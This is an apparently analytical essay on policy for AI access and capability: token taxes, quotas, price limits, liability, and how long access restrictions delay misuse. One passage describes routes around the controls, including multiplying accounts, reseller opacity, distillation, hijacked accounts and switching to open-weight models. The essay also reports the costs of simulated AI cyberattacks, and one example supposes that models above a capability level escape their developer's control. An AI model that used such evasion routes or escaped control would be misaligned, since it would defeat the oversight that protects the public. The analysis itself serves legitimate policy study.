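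With a **price floor** of $15, sellers would supply 150 billion tokens, but customers would buy only 50 billion. Sellers can't compete by cutting the price, so they may offer free credits or faster service instead. They could also change how the model divides text so that each token covers more of it and a customer needs fewer tokens for the same answer. The price per token would then still meet the floor, while the price of an answer fell.

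**Price ceiling.** At $5 per million tokens, customers want 150 billion tokens but sellers supply 50 billion, so two-thirds of the demand goes unmet. If sellers serve people in order of arrival, customers who would have paid $15 will tolerate up to $10 worth of delay per million tokens. Anyone who buys tokens at $5 can also resell them for up to $15, so the final user may pay as much as under the $10 tax, with the difference going to a reseller instead of the public. Sellers may also save money by slowing the service or quietly substituting a cheaper model.

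Suppliers can ration computing even without a legal ceiling. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe how Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC ration orders instead of raising prices until demand matches supply. They think the companies are giving up revenue now to build a larger market. As a result of this rationing, frontier computing is worth far more to buyers than its contract price.

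**Per-user and total quotas.** Suppose ten large customers of Model M use 5 billion tokens a day each and 50,000 small customers use 1 million each, so each group accounts for half the demand. A daily quota of 1 billion tokens per customer cuts the large customers' total use from 50 billion to 10 billion. But sellers now have spare machines, so the price drops to $7.33 and the small customers increase their total use from 50 billion to 63 billion. Overall use falls by only 27%, and it could return to its old level if enough new customers arrived.

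A total quota prevents that, but somebody has to decide who gets the tokens. If the government auctions permits, they sell for $10 per million tokens, and the result for buyers and sellers is the same as under the $10 tax. If it gives the permits to sellers for free, sellers keep the $10 per million tokens. If it also fixes the price customers pay at $10, they want twice as much as the quota allows and the queues return.

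### Ways around the controls

The simplest way to exceed a per-user limit is to open more accounts. At the May 2026 limits, about 333 accounts on Anthropic's lowest tier could together send as many input tokens per minute as one account on the highest. Identity and payment checks make this harder, so a quota works better with vetting.

Resale can also hide users from a model's developer, which may see only one large reseller's account and not the thousands of people behind it. Much resale is legitimate. OpenRouter, for example, is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models and charges a 5.5% fee on the credits they buy. A per-user quota would have to require resellers to identify their customers and report each customer's use. Otherwise, a reseller would count as a single user with enormous demand.

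Distillation can defeat a charge on use. The developer of the copy pays for each of the original model's answers once and can then run the copy as often as it likes, without paying the original seller or any tax on that seller's tokens. If the developer needed a billion output tokens, for example, Fable 5.2 would cost $40,000 at list price, and a tax of $10 per million tokens would add $10,000. That is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train a model. A quota of 50 million tokens a year would be more of an obstacle, because the developer would need 20 accounts or 20 years. Providers can also look for suspicious requests, and according to Finout, a company that sells cost-management software, suspected attempts to distill Anthropic's Fable 5 are sent to a weaker model.

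A customer can also switch to an open-weight model. If another company hosts it, the government can still tax that company's sales, although there are many more hosting companies than frontier laboratories. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 inference providers by late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year. A customer who downloads the model and runs it privately buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking the advanced chips needed to run large models, but this would miss models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

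### How cheap alternatives limit a tax or floor

Prices now vary so widely that a uniform charge would mostly affect weak models. The table uses the November price of Fable 5.2, the July prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reported by the investor Tunguz, and the May price of the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 given by Garicano and Saa-Requejo. It assumes that sellers pass the whole tax on to buyers.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | With a $2 tax | With a $15 floor |
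|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40.00 | $42.00 (up 5%) | $40.00 (no change) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $32.00 (up 7%) | $30.00 (no change) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | $3.20 (up 167%) | $15.00 (12.5 times as much) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $1.15 | $3.15 (up 174%) | $15.00 (13 times as much) |

The floor doesn't affect the two most expensive models, and it gives users of the cheapest ones a strong reason to run an open-weight model themselves. A $10 tax on Fable 5.2 alone would be better targeted, but it would only bring the price back to the $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1, the previous version. A much higher tax would reduce use more, but it would also make the alternatives more attractive.

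Customers do not switch as readily as these prices suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet supplied under 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue (2025), also using OpenRouter data, found that closed models had about 80% of use even though they cost six times as much as open ones on average. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so buyers elsewhere may behave differently. Still, many customers pay for qualities that benchmarks don't measure, and a moderate tax would not drive them all away.

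Open models can hold prices down even when few people switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has set the price level for Chinese APIs since early 2025, including for customers who never moved to DeepSeek. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, customers who place a low value on AI take the cheap open model, and the proprietary seller cuts its mid-range prices to keep the next group from leaving. Such cuts would offset part of a tax on hosted frontier models.

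Customers can avoid a tax on frontier models by switching to an open model only if the open model can do their task. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think open models are close enough to the frontier to limit frontier prices. A commenter on their essay, who had co-written a proposal for a European "CERN for AI", replied that independent tests show Chinese open models falling further behind. If the commenter is right, the tax would be harder to avoid for the most demanding work, whether useful or harmful, but easy to avoid for work an older model can do.

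A fixed charge also grows over time relative to the price of cheap models. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices in the cheapest tier halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. If that decline continued for 2.2 years, a model like GPT-5.6 Luna would cost $0.30 per million output tokens, and the $2 tax would be almost seven times its price. For a flagship still selling at $40, the tax would remain 5% of the price.

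## When does theory favour a cap, a price or both?

In the invented market for Model M, a $10 tax and an auctioned quota of 50 billion tokens a day had the same effect only because the regulator knew how much customers would buy at every price. When demand is uncertain, a tax fixes the government's charge but not the amount of use, and a quota does the reverse. Suppose customers want 60 billion more tokens a day at every price than the regulator expected. Under the tax, sellers raise their own price as they supply more, so buyers pay $18 per million tokens instead of $15, and daily use rises by only 30 billion tokens, to 80 billion. Under the quota, use stays at 50 billion, but buyers are now willing to pay $21 per million tokens, so the price of a permit rises from $10 to $16.

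### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which of these two errors does less damage. In its model, a regulator wants firms to supply some restraint. For a polluter that means cleaner air, and for an AI company it could mean tokens not sold or capability not built. The regulator must set either a price or a quantity before it knows what restraint will cost, and then keep to it for a while.

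Each extra unit of restraint does less good than the one before, and *b* is the rate at which this marginal benefit falls. Each extra unit also costs more than the one before, and *c* is the rate at which this marginal cost rises. A shock with variance s² moves the marginal cost up or down by the same amount at every level of restraint. Firms see the shock before they act, but the regulator doesn't. If the curves are roughly straight near the target, the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is:

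Δ = s²(c − b)/(2c²)

A price is better than a quantity when *c* is larger than *b*, and worse when *c* is smaller. The table shows why, using an example in which *c* is 1 and the shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that s² is also 1. It covers the case where restraint costs more than expected, but a shock in the other direction gives the same losses.

| | b = 4 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal change in restraint | −0.20 | −0.67 |
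| Change under a fixed quantity | 0 | 0 |
| Change under a fixed price | −1 | −1 |
| Loss under a fixed quantity | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Loss under a fixed price | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| Advantage of the price | −1.50 | 0.25 |

Firms respond to the shock by cutting restraint by a full unit if they face a fixed price, and not at all if they face a fixed quantity. When *b* is 4, the harm from lost restraint rises steeply, so the ideal cut is only a fifth of a unit and the fixed quantity comes much closer to it. When *b* is 0.5, the ideal cut is two-thirds of a unit and the fixed price comes closer.

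Weitzman illustrates a steep benefit with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so the government does better to order the number it needs. Offering a price and letting airlines decide how many flights to supply would keep costs down, but it could produce the wrong number.

The variance s² affects how much the choice matters but not which control is better, so not knowing what restraint would cost the AI industry is no reason to prefer either one. Uncertainty about the slopes, however, can change which is better. If *c* is close to zero, a small mistake in the price produces a huge mistake in the quantity, and Weitzman concludes that prices can go disastrously wrong more often than quantities can. In the example with *b* at 0.5, the price loses its advantage if the standard deviation of firms' response to a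 price change is as large as the average response.

### What the slopes mean for AI

For AI, *b* depends on how quickly the harm from one more step of capability or use increases. The increase is steep near the point where a model would first enable a novice to carry out a biological attack, because slightly too little restraint there could be catastrophic. It is probably much flatter for the disruption of work, since the thousandth firm to automate its call centre causes about as much disruption as the nine-hundredth. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* draws the same distinction and favours caps for catastrophic risks and taxes for unemployment.

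A price can achieve much more than a cap when each extra unit does about as much harm as the last. This is true of greenhouse gases because they build up over decades, so one year's emissions add little to the total. In a simulation of worldwide emissions, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* found that the best tax brought five times the gains of the best permit policy.

The slope *c* depends on how much more customers lose with each further cut in use. Customers who must cut their use of Model M by 5% can drop their least useful queries, but a 50% cut would affect work they value highly. *c* is then steep, which strengthens the case for a price. If a rival model is almost as good and costs about the same, *c* is nearly flat. A small error in the tax would then drive almost everyone away from Model M if the tax were too high, or change almost nothing if it were too low. Nobody has measured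 either slope for AI, so any claim about which harms are steep is based on argument rather than measurement.

The number of firms or customers also matters. A single price leads those who can cut back cheaply to cut back most, whereas a separate fixed quota for each one ignores such differences. Weitzman shows that if *n* similar producers have independent cost shocks of the same size, the advantage of a price becomes:

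Δₙ = s²/(2c) − b × s²/(2nc²)

With *b* at 4 and the other values at 1, a price does worse than a cap by 1.5 when there is one producer, equally well when there are four, and better by 0.3 when there are ten. If the shocks all move together, extra producers make no difference. Only a few laboratories build frontier models, and they use similar methods, so their costs of restraint probably move together. Their customers are far more numerous and varied. These differences favour a cap on what laboratories build and a price on what customers use, although tradable quotas would give customers much of the same flexibility.

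Ease of monitoring supports the same conclusion. Weitzman notes that a price is at a disadvantage when a regulator can easily check whether someone has met a standard but can't easily measure by how much. For example, an inspector can see which equipment a mine has installed but not how much pollution is seeping into the ground. Likewise, a test for a dangerous ability works better as a pass or fail than as the basis for a graded tax. Tokens would be easier to tax because companies already count them for billing.

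### Why a mixed scheme can beat either control alone

A regulator can combine price and quantity controls. In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed a fixed supply of tradable permits with limits on how far the permit price can move. As Meunier, Montero and Ponssard (2016) describe it, the regulator issues extra permits if the price reaches a ceiling and buys permits back if it falls to a floor. California's carbon market has both a price ceiling and a price floor.

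The market for Model M shows how this helps. Suppose an extra million tokens does $0.20 of harm for each billion tokens people use that day. At 50 billion tokens, the harm is $10 per million, so a tax of $10 per million and a quota of 50 billion are both right if demand is as expected. Marginal harm and the marginal cost of restraint have the same slope here, so Weitzman's formula gives a tie. The table shows daily use in billions of tokens. In the first row, customers want 60 billion fewer tokens than expected at any given price, and in the last row they want 60 billion more. Use under the tax changes by only half as much, because sellers' prices change too.

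| Demand | Tax of $10 | Quota of 50 billion | Quota with a $7 floor and a $13 ceiling | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| As expected | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong | 80 | 50 | 65 | 65 |

When demand is strong, the tax allows 15 billion tokens too many and the quota allows 15 billion too few. Either error costs society $45,000 a day. Under the mixed scheme, companies buy permits for another 15 billion tokens at $13 per million, which equals the harm done by the last million. The match is exact only because the example has three levels of demand. If demand could take any value, one price floor and one price ceiling would match the harm less closely, but they could still work better than either control alone.

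Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, explains why the best mix of a tax and a quota can't do worse than the best tax or the best quota alone. A regulator that can choose any mix can also choose either one, because both are special cases of a mixed scheme. A tax is a mixed scheme in which the only permits are those sold at the ceiling price, and a quota is one with a ceiling too high for the permit price to reach.

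Stranlund also works out how to set the number of permits and the price ceiling when a scheme has no price floor. The regulator should issue fewer permits than under a pure quota, because companies can pay to exceed the limit if restraint proves expensive. If each unit does the same harm, the ceiling should equal the best pure tax. If each additional unit does more harm than the last, the ceiling should be higher than that tax. The more steeply marginal harm rises, the higher the ceiling should be and the less often companies should reach it. For a harm that jumps sharply at a threshold, such as a model that would make mass-casualty attacks easy, this amounts to a plain cap, since no fee could justify letting a developer cross the threshold.

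The static comparison also leaves out the effect of price limits on innovation. *The Design of Permit Schemes and Environmental Innovation* found that price limits weaken the incentive to innovate, though a regulator might avoid this by committing to the details of the scheme in advance. A laboratory that can always buy more permits at $13 gains less from inventing a safeguard that would reduce the number it needs.

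Permit trading may not be possible if only a handful of companies take part, because they would not form a competitive market. Christiansen and Smith (2013), in *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty*, therefore study a different mix, in which the government taxes emissions and also requires firms to use a given clean technology. A firm must choose its technology before it knows the price of its product, but can adjust its output afterwards. Clean technology does the most good when output is high, which is also when an extra unit of pollution does the most harm. A firm that pays the same tax on every unit has no reason to take this into account, so a single tax rate can't lead it to choose both the right technology and the right output. By the same reasoning, a tax on tokens might not lead to enough investment in safeguards, which a laboratory has to build before it knows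 how popular a model will be.

### Capability and access as two variables

Weitzman's basic model and Roberts and Spence's scheme each cover the control of one quantity. A regulator of frontier AI can control two, how capable models are and how much people use them. *Prices vs Quantities with Multiple Pollutants* (Ambec and Coria, 2011) covers a similar problem, with two pollutants and firms that know their own costs better than the regulator does. If cleaning up one pollutant makes the other cheaper to clean up, the best policy is sometimes a tax on one and a quota on the other. If cleaning up one makes the other more expensive to clean up, it is better to tax both or set quotas for both.

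An AI company could fit either case. If it stops at a weaker model, it attracts less demand, so it gives up less by limiting use. But stopping also frees research chips that could serve customers, and the company gives up more if limits on use keep it from using them.

The following illustration has invented numbers and does not come from any published study. It shows how an access control can change the best capability cap. Let *q* be a model's capability and *m* the weight of misuse. Each unit of use brings benefits of 10q and misuse costs of mq², so its net value is:

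V = 10q − mq²

Benefits grow in proportion to capability, *q*, while the cost of misuse grows with the square of capability. Net value peaks at 25/*m*, when *q* is 5/*m*. If *m* is 1, the best cap is 5 and the net value is 25. Suppose developers would reach a capability of 10 without any controls.

Adding an access control could lower or raise *m*. A quota that mostly obstructs attackers might halve it, while a higher price that mostly drives away honest users might raise it to 1.25.

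| Access control | m | Value with no cap (q = 10) | Value with a cap of 5 | What the cap of 5 adds | Best cap | Value at the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Quota | 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | −12.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Higher price | 1.25 | −25 | 18.75 | 43.75 | 4 | 20 |

The values for the quota leave out the loss to honest heavy users, who would have paid for the work it prevents. If that loss is below 25, the regulator should impose the quota and raise the cap to 10.

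On its own, a cap of 5 adds 25. With the quota, the same cap subtracts 12.5 because it holds back a model that now does more good than harm. The quota makes the cap less worthwhile, so the two are substitutes. With the higher price, the cap adds 43.75, so the price and the cap are complements. But two controls can be complements because one of them is a mistake. Here, the price increase lowers the best result the regulator can achieve from 25 to 20, so the regulator would do better to withdraw it.

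The same rule holds for any values in this model. Raising the cap slightly adds 10 − 2mq to the value of each unit of use. An access control that lowers *m* increases this amount and so strengthens the case for a looser cap, while one that raises *m* strengthens the case for a tighter cap.

### What the result depends on

**One harm or several.** The quota could replace the cap because misuse by customers was the only harm. Suppose that models above a capability of 7 are also likely to escape their developer's control during internal use, whatever customers are allowed to do. The quota alone would let developers go on to a capability of 10, so the regulator also has to forbid any *q* above 7. With both controls, a model at that limit has a value of 45.5 minus the quota's cost to honest heavy users. A cap alone could achieve a value of no more than 25, so both controls are needed as long as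 that cost is less than 20.5.

Even so, the two are not strict complements, because the quota would have been worth up to 25 without the limit at 7, instead of 20.5 with it. A regulator can need two controls because each deals with a harm that the other misses, even if neither makes the other more effective.

Neither control works exactly as intended, because capability scores are uncertain and customers can evade quotas. If a model's true capability may be 2 above or 2 below its measured level, a regulator that must keep it under 7 has to set the cap at 5. With the quota in place, this lowers the expected value from 45.5 to 35.5, so an accurate test would be worth 10.

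A leaky quota can do more damage, because the regulator may relax the cap in the belief that the quota is working. Suppose the regulator expects *m* to fall to 0.5 and raises the cap to 10, but evasion keeps *m* at 0.8. The value is then 20, even before counting the burden on honest users, compared with 25 from a cap of 5 and no quota. Raising the cap to 10 is better only if *m* falls below 0.75. A regulator should therefore check that an access control works before loosening a capability cap because of it.

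A control on use lowers *m* only if it removes a larger share of the harmful use than of the honest use. Suppose 1,000 people use Model M equally and ten of them are attackers. If vetting removes five attackers and nobody else, the attackers' share falls from 1% to about 0.5%. If a price increase drives away 200 honest users and no attackers, their share rises to 1.25%. The ten attackers do no more harm than before, but there is less honest use to offset that harm, so the best cap is lower.

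A price increase could also reduce misuse, for example if most of it came from people who were only curious and had little money. felipecalerof raises the possibility that the riskiest users are also willing to pay the most, in which case a tax would mainly drive out safer users. Theory can't settle which case is more common, but a price increase can substitute for a cap in the first and be a reason for a tighter cap in the second.

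### Safety rules and liability

Economists have studied a similar combination of policies to control accidents. A safety rule applies before an accident, much as a capability cap would, while liability makes a company pay afterwards. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, ask whether the two are substitutes or complements. They compare liability to a price control because it leads a company to weigh the harm it might cause against the cost of preventing it.

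Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if a court finds that it took less care than the law required. Kolstad and colleagues consider a company that can't be sure how much care the court will require. Extra care then benefits the company by reducing the expected damage and making the court less likely to find it negligent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company is already taking the socially best amount of care. Expected accident costs are 10, and one more unit of care would cost the company 2 and reduce them by 2. The company thinks it has an even chance of being found negligent, so it counts only half the reduction, or 1. If the legal standard could lie anywhere in a range 20 units wide, one more unit of care also cuts the chance of liability by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5. The total benefit to the company is 1.5, less than the cost of 2, so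 it will take too little care. If the range is only 5 units wide, the chance falls by 20 points, which is worth 2. The total benefit is then 3, so the company will take too much care.

In their model, adding a minimum safety rule always makes the company more careful, so the rule helps when liability alone produces too little care and does harm when liability alone produces too much. When the rule helps, it should be less strict than it would be without liability, because the fear of a lawsuit makes the company take more care than the rule requires.

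Kolstad and colleagues name genetic engineering as a technology whose legal standard is very uncertain. Frontier AI probably resembles it, since courts have had little time to decide what care a developer owes. That would make a safety rule and liability complements and justify a somewhat looser capability cap than a regulator would choose without liability.

Later work narrowed the result. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the derivation ignored the fact that a company pays only when a court finds it liable. They showed that the argument still works if damages equal the harm expected in advance and the probability of an accident doesn't depend on the same uncertainty as the court's decision. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, made the deeper objection that a safety rule alone could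 always bring about the right amount of care in the model of Kolstad and colleagues. Kolstad and colleagues explain why a government that already uses liability might add a safety rule, but not why a government with a good safety rule would need liability.

Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* argues that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little to write a good rule for everyone, and liability is weak because some victims never sue and some injurers can't pay. Schmitz replies that courts could make up for missing lawsuits by awarding higher damages. If they did, and if all injurers were equally wealthy, one of the two would be enough.

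Schmitz finds that combining a safety rule with liability can be best when injurers differ in wealth. Liability doesn't deter people who could never pay damages, so the rule sets a minimum level of care for them, while liability leads wealthier injurers to take more care where they could do more harm. Liability would influence a hospital or bank that uses Model M, because it has assets and a reputation to lose, but not an anonymous attacker, who has neither.

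Schmitz adds that nobody would need to face both controls if the regulator could set a different standard for each level of wealth. A company that hosts its models could do something similar by vetting customers and offering its strongest model only to those who can pay for the damage they cause. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, and money can't compensate the dead. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* found that a safety rule may be needed alongside liability when victims are only partly compensated, for example because they die or are seriously injured.

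### Where the comparison with pollution fails

A regulator could have good reason to ban the resale of tokens, even though trading would lower the cost of restraint. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas may be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Pollution models often assume that it doesn't matter who pollutes. Stranlund's, for example, deals with a pollutant that mixes evenly, so only the total counts. But it matters who uses tokens, because a million of them can help a student revise or help an attacker break into a power station, and permit trading would send them to whoever pays more. felipecalerof has the same doubt about trading permits for computation, since an operation at a frontier laboratory is not interchangeable with one at a start-up.

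Weitzman's main formula assumes that surprises about the cost of restraint are unrelated to surprises about its benefit. This is reasonable when the cost depends on a factory's equipment and the benefit depends on the weather. For AI, the cost and benefit may well rise together. If Model M turns out to be unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software, it becomes more useful to both defenders and attackers, so restricting it costs more but also prevents more harm. Under a fixed tax, use of the model would increase just when it had become more dangerous.

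Weitzman's correction for this case subtracts the covariance of the two shocks, divided by *c*, from the advantage of a price. In the example with *b* at 0.5, that advantage was 0.25. If both shocks have a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.25 between them would eliminate it, and a stronger correlation would favour the quantity. A harm that rises smoothly is therefore not enough to justify a tax on abilities that are useful for both attack and defence. But if a new safeguard makes a model both more useful and less dangerous, the correlation is negative and the case for a price is stronger.

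A tax on computation makes safety work more expensive, unlike a tax on pollution, which discourages only the pollution. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers who divide their computation between performance and safety. Performance grows with the computation used for it, raised to the power β. Safety grows with the computation used for safety, raised to the power α, divided by performance raised to the power θ, because stronger systems may be harder to make safe. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computation makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

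Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a higher price makes each developer halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the measure of safety rises by 19%, because the weaker systems are much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, it falls by 16%, because the loss of safety research matters more. The model doesn't establish which value of θ is realistic, but it shows that a uniform tax on computation could backfire. This is a reason to exempt safety research if auditors can identify it.

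Training decisions are also lumpier than most decisions about pollution. Weitzman notes that there may be no price that leads to a given quantity when costs and benefits don't have the usual smooth curvature. Suppose a laboratory expects to earn $10 billion from a small model, $14 billion from a medium one and $30 billion from a large one, because the leader captures most of the market. The models need one, two and three units of computation respectively. A tax would have to exceed $16 billion per unit to make the medium model more profitable than the large one, but above $4 billion per unit the small model is more profitable than the medium one. A cap of two units would therefore lead the laboratory to choose the medium model when no uniform tax could.

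The choice between a price and a quantity matters less when a regulator can correct its mistakes quickly. Weitzman points out that it would not matter at all if the regulator could adjust continually and firms responded at once. A provider can change a rate limit or a token price within days, so an error in controlling a hosted model need not last long. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Baldursson et al. (2004) re-examined Weitzman's question for decisions that firms can't reverse and found that accounting for irreversibility changes the conclusions. For AI, irreversibility favours a cautious initial limit on open release, since the regulator can loosen a strict limit later but can't undo the effects of a lax one. The drawback is the overhang that builds up while the limit is in force.

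## Do limits on access reduce misuse, or only delay it?

A limit on access prevents misuse permanently only if the people it shuts out never get an equally capable model elsewhere. If they get one a year later, the limit has delayed them by a year. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use the time and whether the limit restricts them too.

### How falling costs weaken a control

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a dangerous ability. Other actors weigh the ability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. That cost tends to fall as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the ability worth acquiring. Governments will tolerate access by only some of them. The authorities therefore have more actors to watch or block each year,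 and a control can weaken even if its rules stay the same.

Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Sytsma's, that an ability costs $10 million to acquire and ten actors think it is worth that much. The cost halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of interested actors. If the authorities can track 500 actors, they will fall behind after 5.6 years. A control that doubles the cost from the start delays this by one year, to 6.6 years. In general, if the cost halves every *h* years, multiplying it by *k* adds a delay of *h* × log₂ *k* years, so even a tenfold increase adds only 3.3 years here.

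Doubling the number of actors the authorities can track also adds one year of delay. If they could double it every year, they would never fall behind. Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. A control regime fails only if several conditions hold at once, and policy can influence some of them. Still, Sytsma expects export controls and cloud access rules to delay the spread of an ability rather than contain it permanently.

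Sytsma would use that time to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, these include materials, equipment and practical skill, which may stay scarce after capable models become common. This advice is harder to apply to cyberattacks, which need few scarce inputs besides the model and a vulnerable target.

Unlike the control in the example, a token tax doesn't have to shrink as costs fall. An attacker who values an answer at $40 won't pay a $50 tax on it, however cheap the computation becomes. A tax could therefore stop some misuse permanently, if the attacker can't get the same answer from an untaxed model.

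### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models now match closed ones within months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on 70 short tests of cyberattack skills, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

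Other estimates vary with the tests and the date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with those on private ones.

| Source | Abilities tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 |
| AISI, open models from 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
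| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, from January to May 2026 | General | About 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark more easily than for one they have never seen, so the longer lag on private benchmarks may be more accurate. AISI and Epoch AI use different cybersecurity tests, and their results together don't establish whether the gap is still narrowing. Even when the lag is short, open models can be less capable than the current frontier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

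Some people who can download a model can't run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A small criminal group could pay a hosting company instead, but that company could monitor the group's requests. The hardware barrier falls with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

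Besides open weights, Commey lists theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and independent development as ways around a restriction. If each route opens at a random time with a constant average rate, an attacker's overall rate of success is the sum of the separate rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that theft would take four years on average, a reseller two years and an open-weight substitute six months. The rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 2 a year, or 2.75 in total, so the average wait is 4.4 months. Closing the reseller route would add only about a month, while doubling the average wait for an open-weight substitute instead would add two and a half months.

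### Whom a price or a quota stops

How much a higher price deters an attacker depends on what an attack costs now. AISI's main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The simulation had no active defenders, so an attack on a well-protected company would probably take more attempts. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

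A larger budget can buy original research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours and with roughly $100,000 in API charges. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. A second project, on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, also cost about $100,000 and produced a billion output tokens. Both projects were legitimate research, and neither result affected a system in use. The figures exclude researchers' wages and the months that staff spent checking results.

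The table compares three kinds of attacker. Its entries are rough assumptions, since nobody has surveyed attackers' budgets.

| | Casual misuser | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI | Tens or hundreds of dollars | Thousands of dollars or more, if the attack pays | Millions of dollars |
| Patience | Hours or days | Weeks | Years |
| Volume needed | Usually low | High when attacking many targets | High, but can run its own machines |

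Suppose the government taxed Opus at $10 per million tokens, counting both input and output, and left GLM-5.2 untaxed. The 100-million-token run would then cost $1,085 with Opus and still $46 with GLM-5.2. The tax would make Opus too expensive for most casual misusers, but those with enough skill to set up GLM-5.2 could switch. A state could pay the tax, as could a criminal group that expected a $50,000 ransom. The same tax would have added at least $10,000, or about 10%, to the cost of the cipher project.

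Quotas and rate limits delay an attack more than they add to its cost. At one million tokens a day per account, the simulated attack would take one account 100 days, and the cipher project would take at least 1,000. A casual misuser would probably give up. A state could wait, but would have little reason to wait 1,000 days if an open model might do the work much sooner. A group with a hundred accounts could finish the simulated attack in a day.

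LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* reports that operators Anthropic linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts for distillation, with almost three million exchanges on the busiest day, or about 860 per account. With a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account, they would have needed about 30,000 accounts to match that volume.

Price has even less effect on people who use somebody else's account. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes attacks in which the owner of the hijacked model bore the cost. A spending cap on each account could limit both the owner's losses and the attacker's use of the model.

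A higher price can also make misuse harder to detect. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between channels that society can and can't monitor. Depending on the conditions, changing the relative costs may move people toward the channels society can monitor, have little effect or push them toward the others. Suppose an attacker would spend $100 on a hosted model or $130, including setup effort, on a private copy of an open one. With a $20 tax on the hosted model, the attacker would still choose it. A $50 tax would make the private copy cheaper, and if the attacker switched, the hosted model's developer would lose the chance to notice the attack and close the account.

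### What records of misuse can tell us

Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026), the share of cases involving medium- and high-risk actors rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. About two-thirds of all the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Anthropic chose accounts for which it had enough detail, so these percentages don't measure how common misuse is. Better detection could also explain part of the rise in serious cases.

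CyberScoop reports that, according to Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, AI has removed the advantage in skill that states once had over ordinary criminals. The cases in the report ranged from a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations to a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. If attackers need less skill, their access to models matters more, which strengthens the case for controlling access. But more people can then also use an uncontrolled model.

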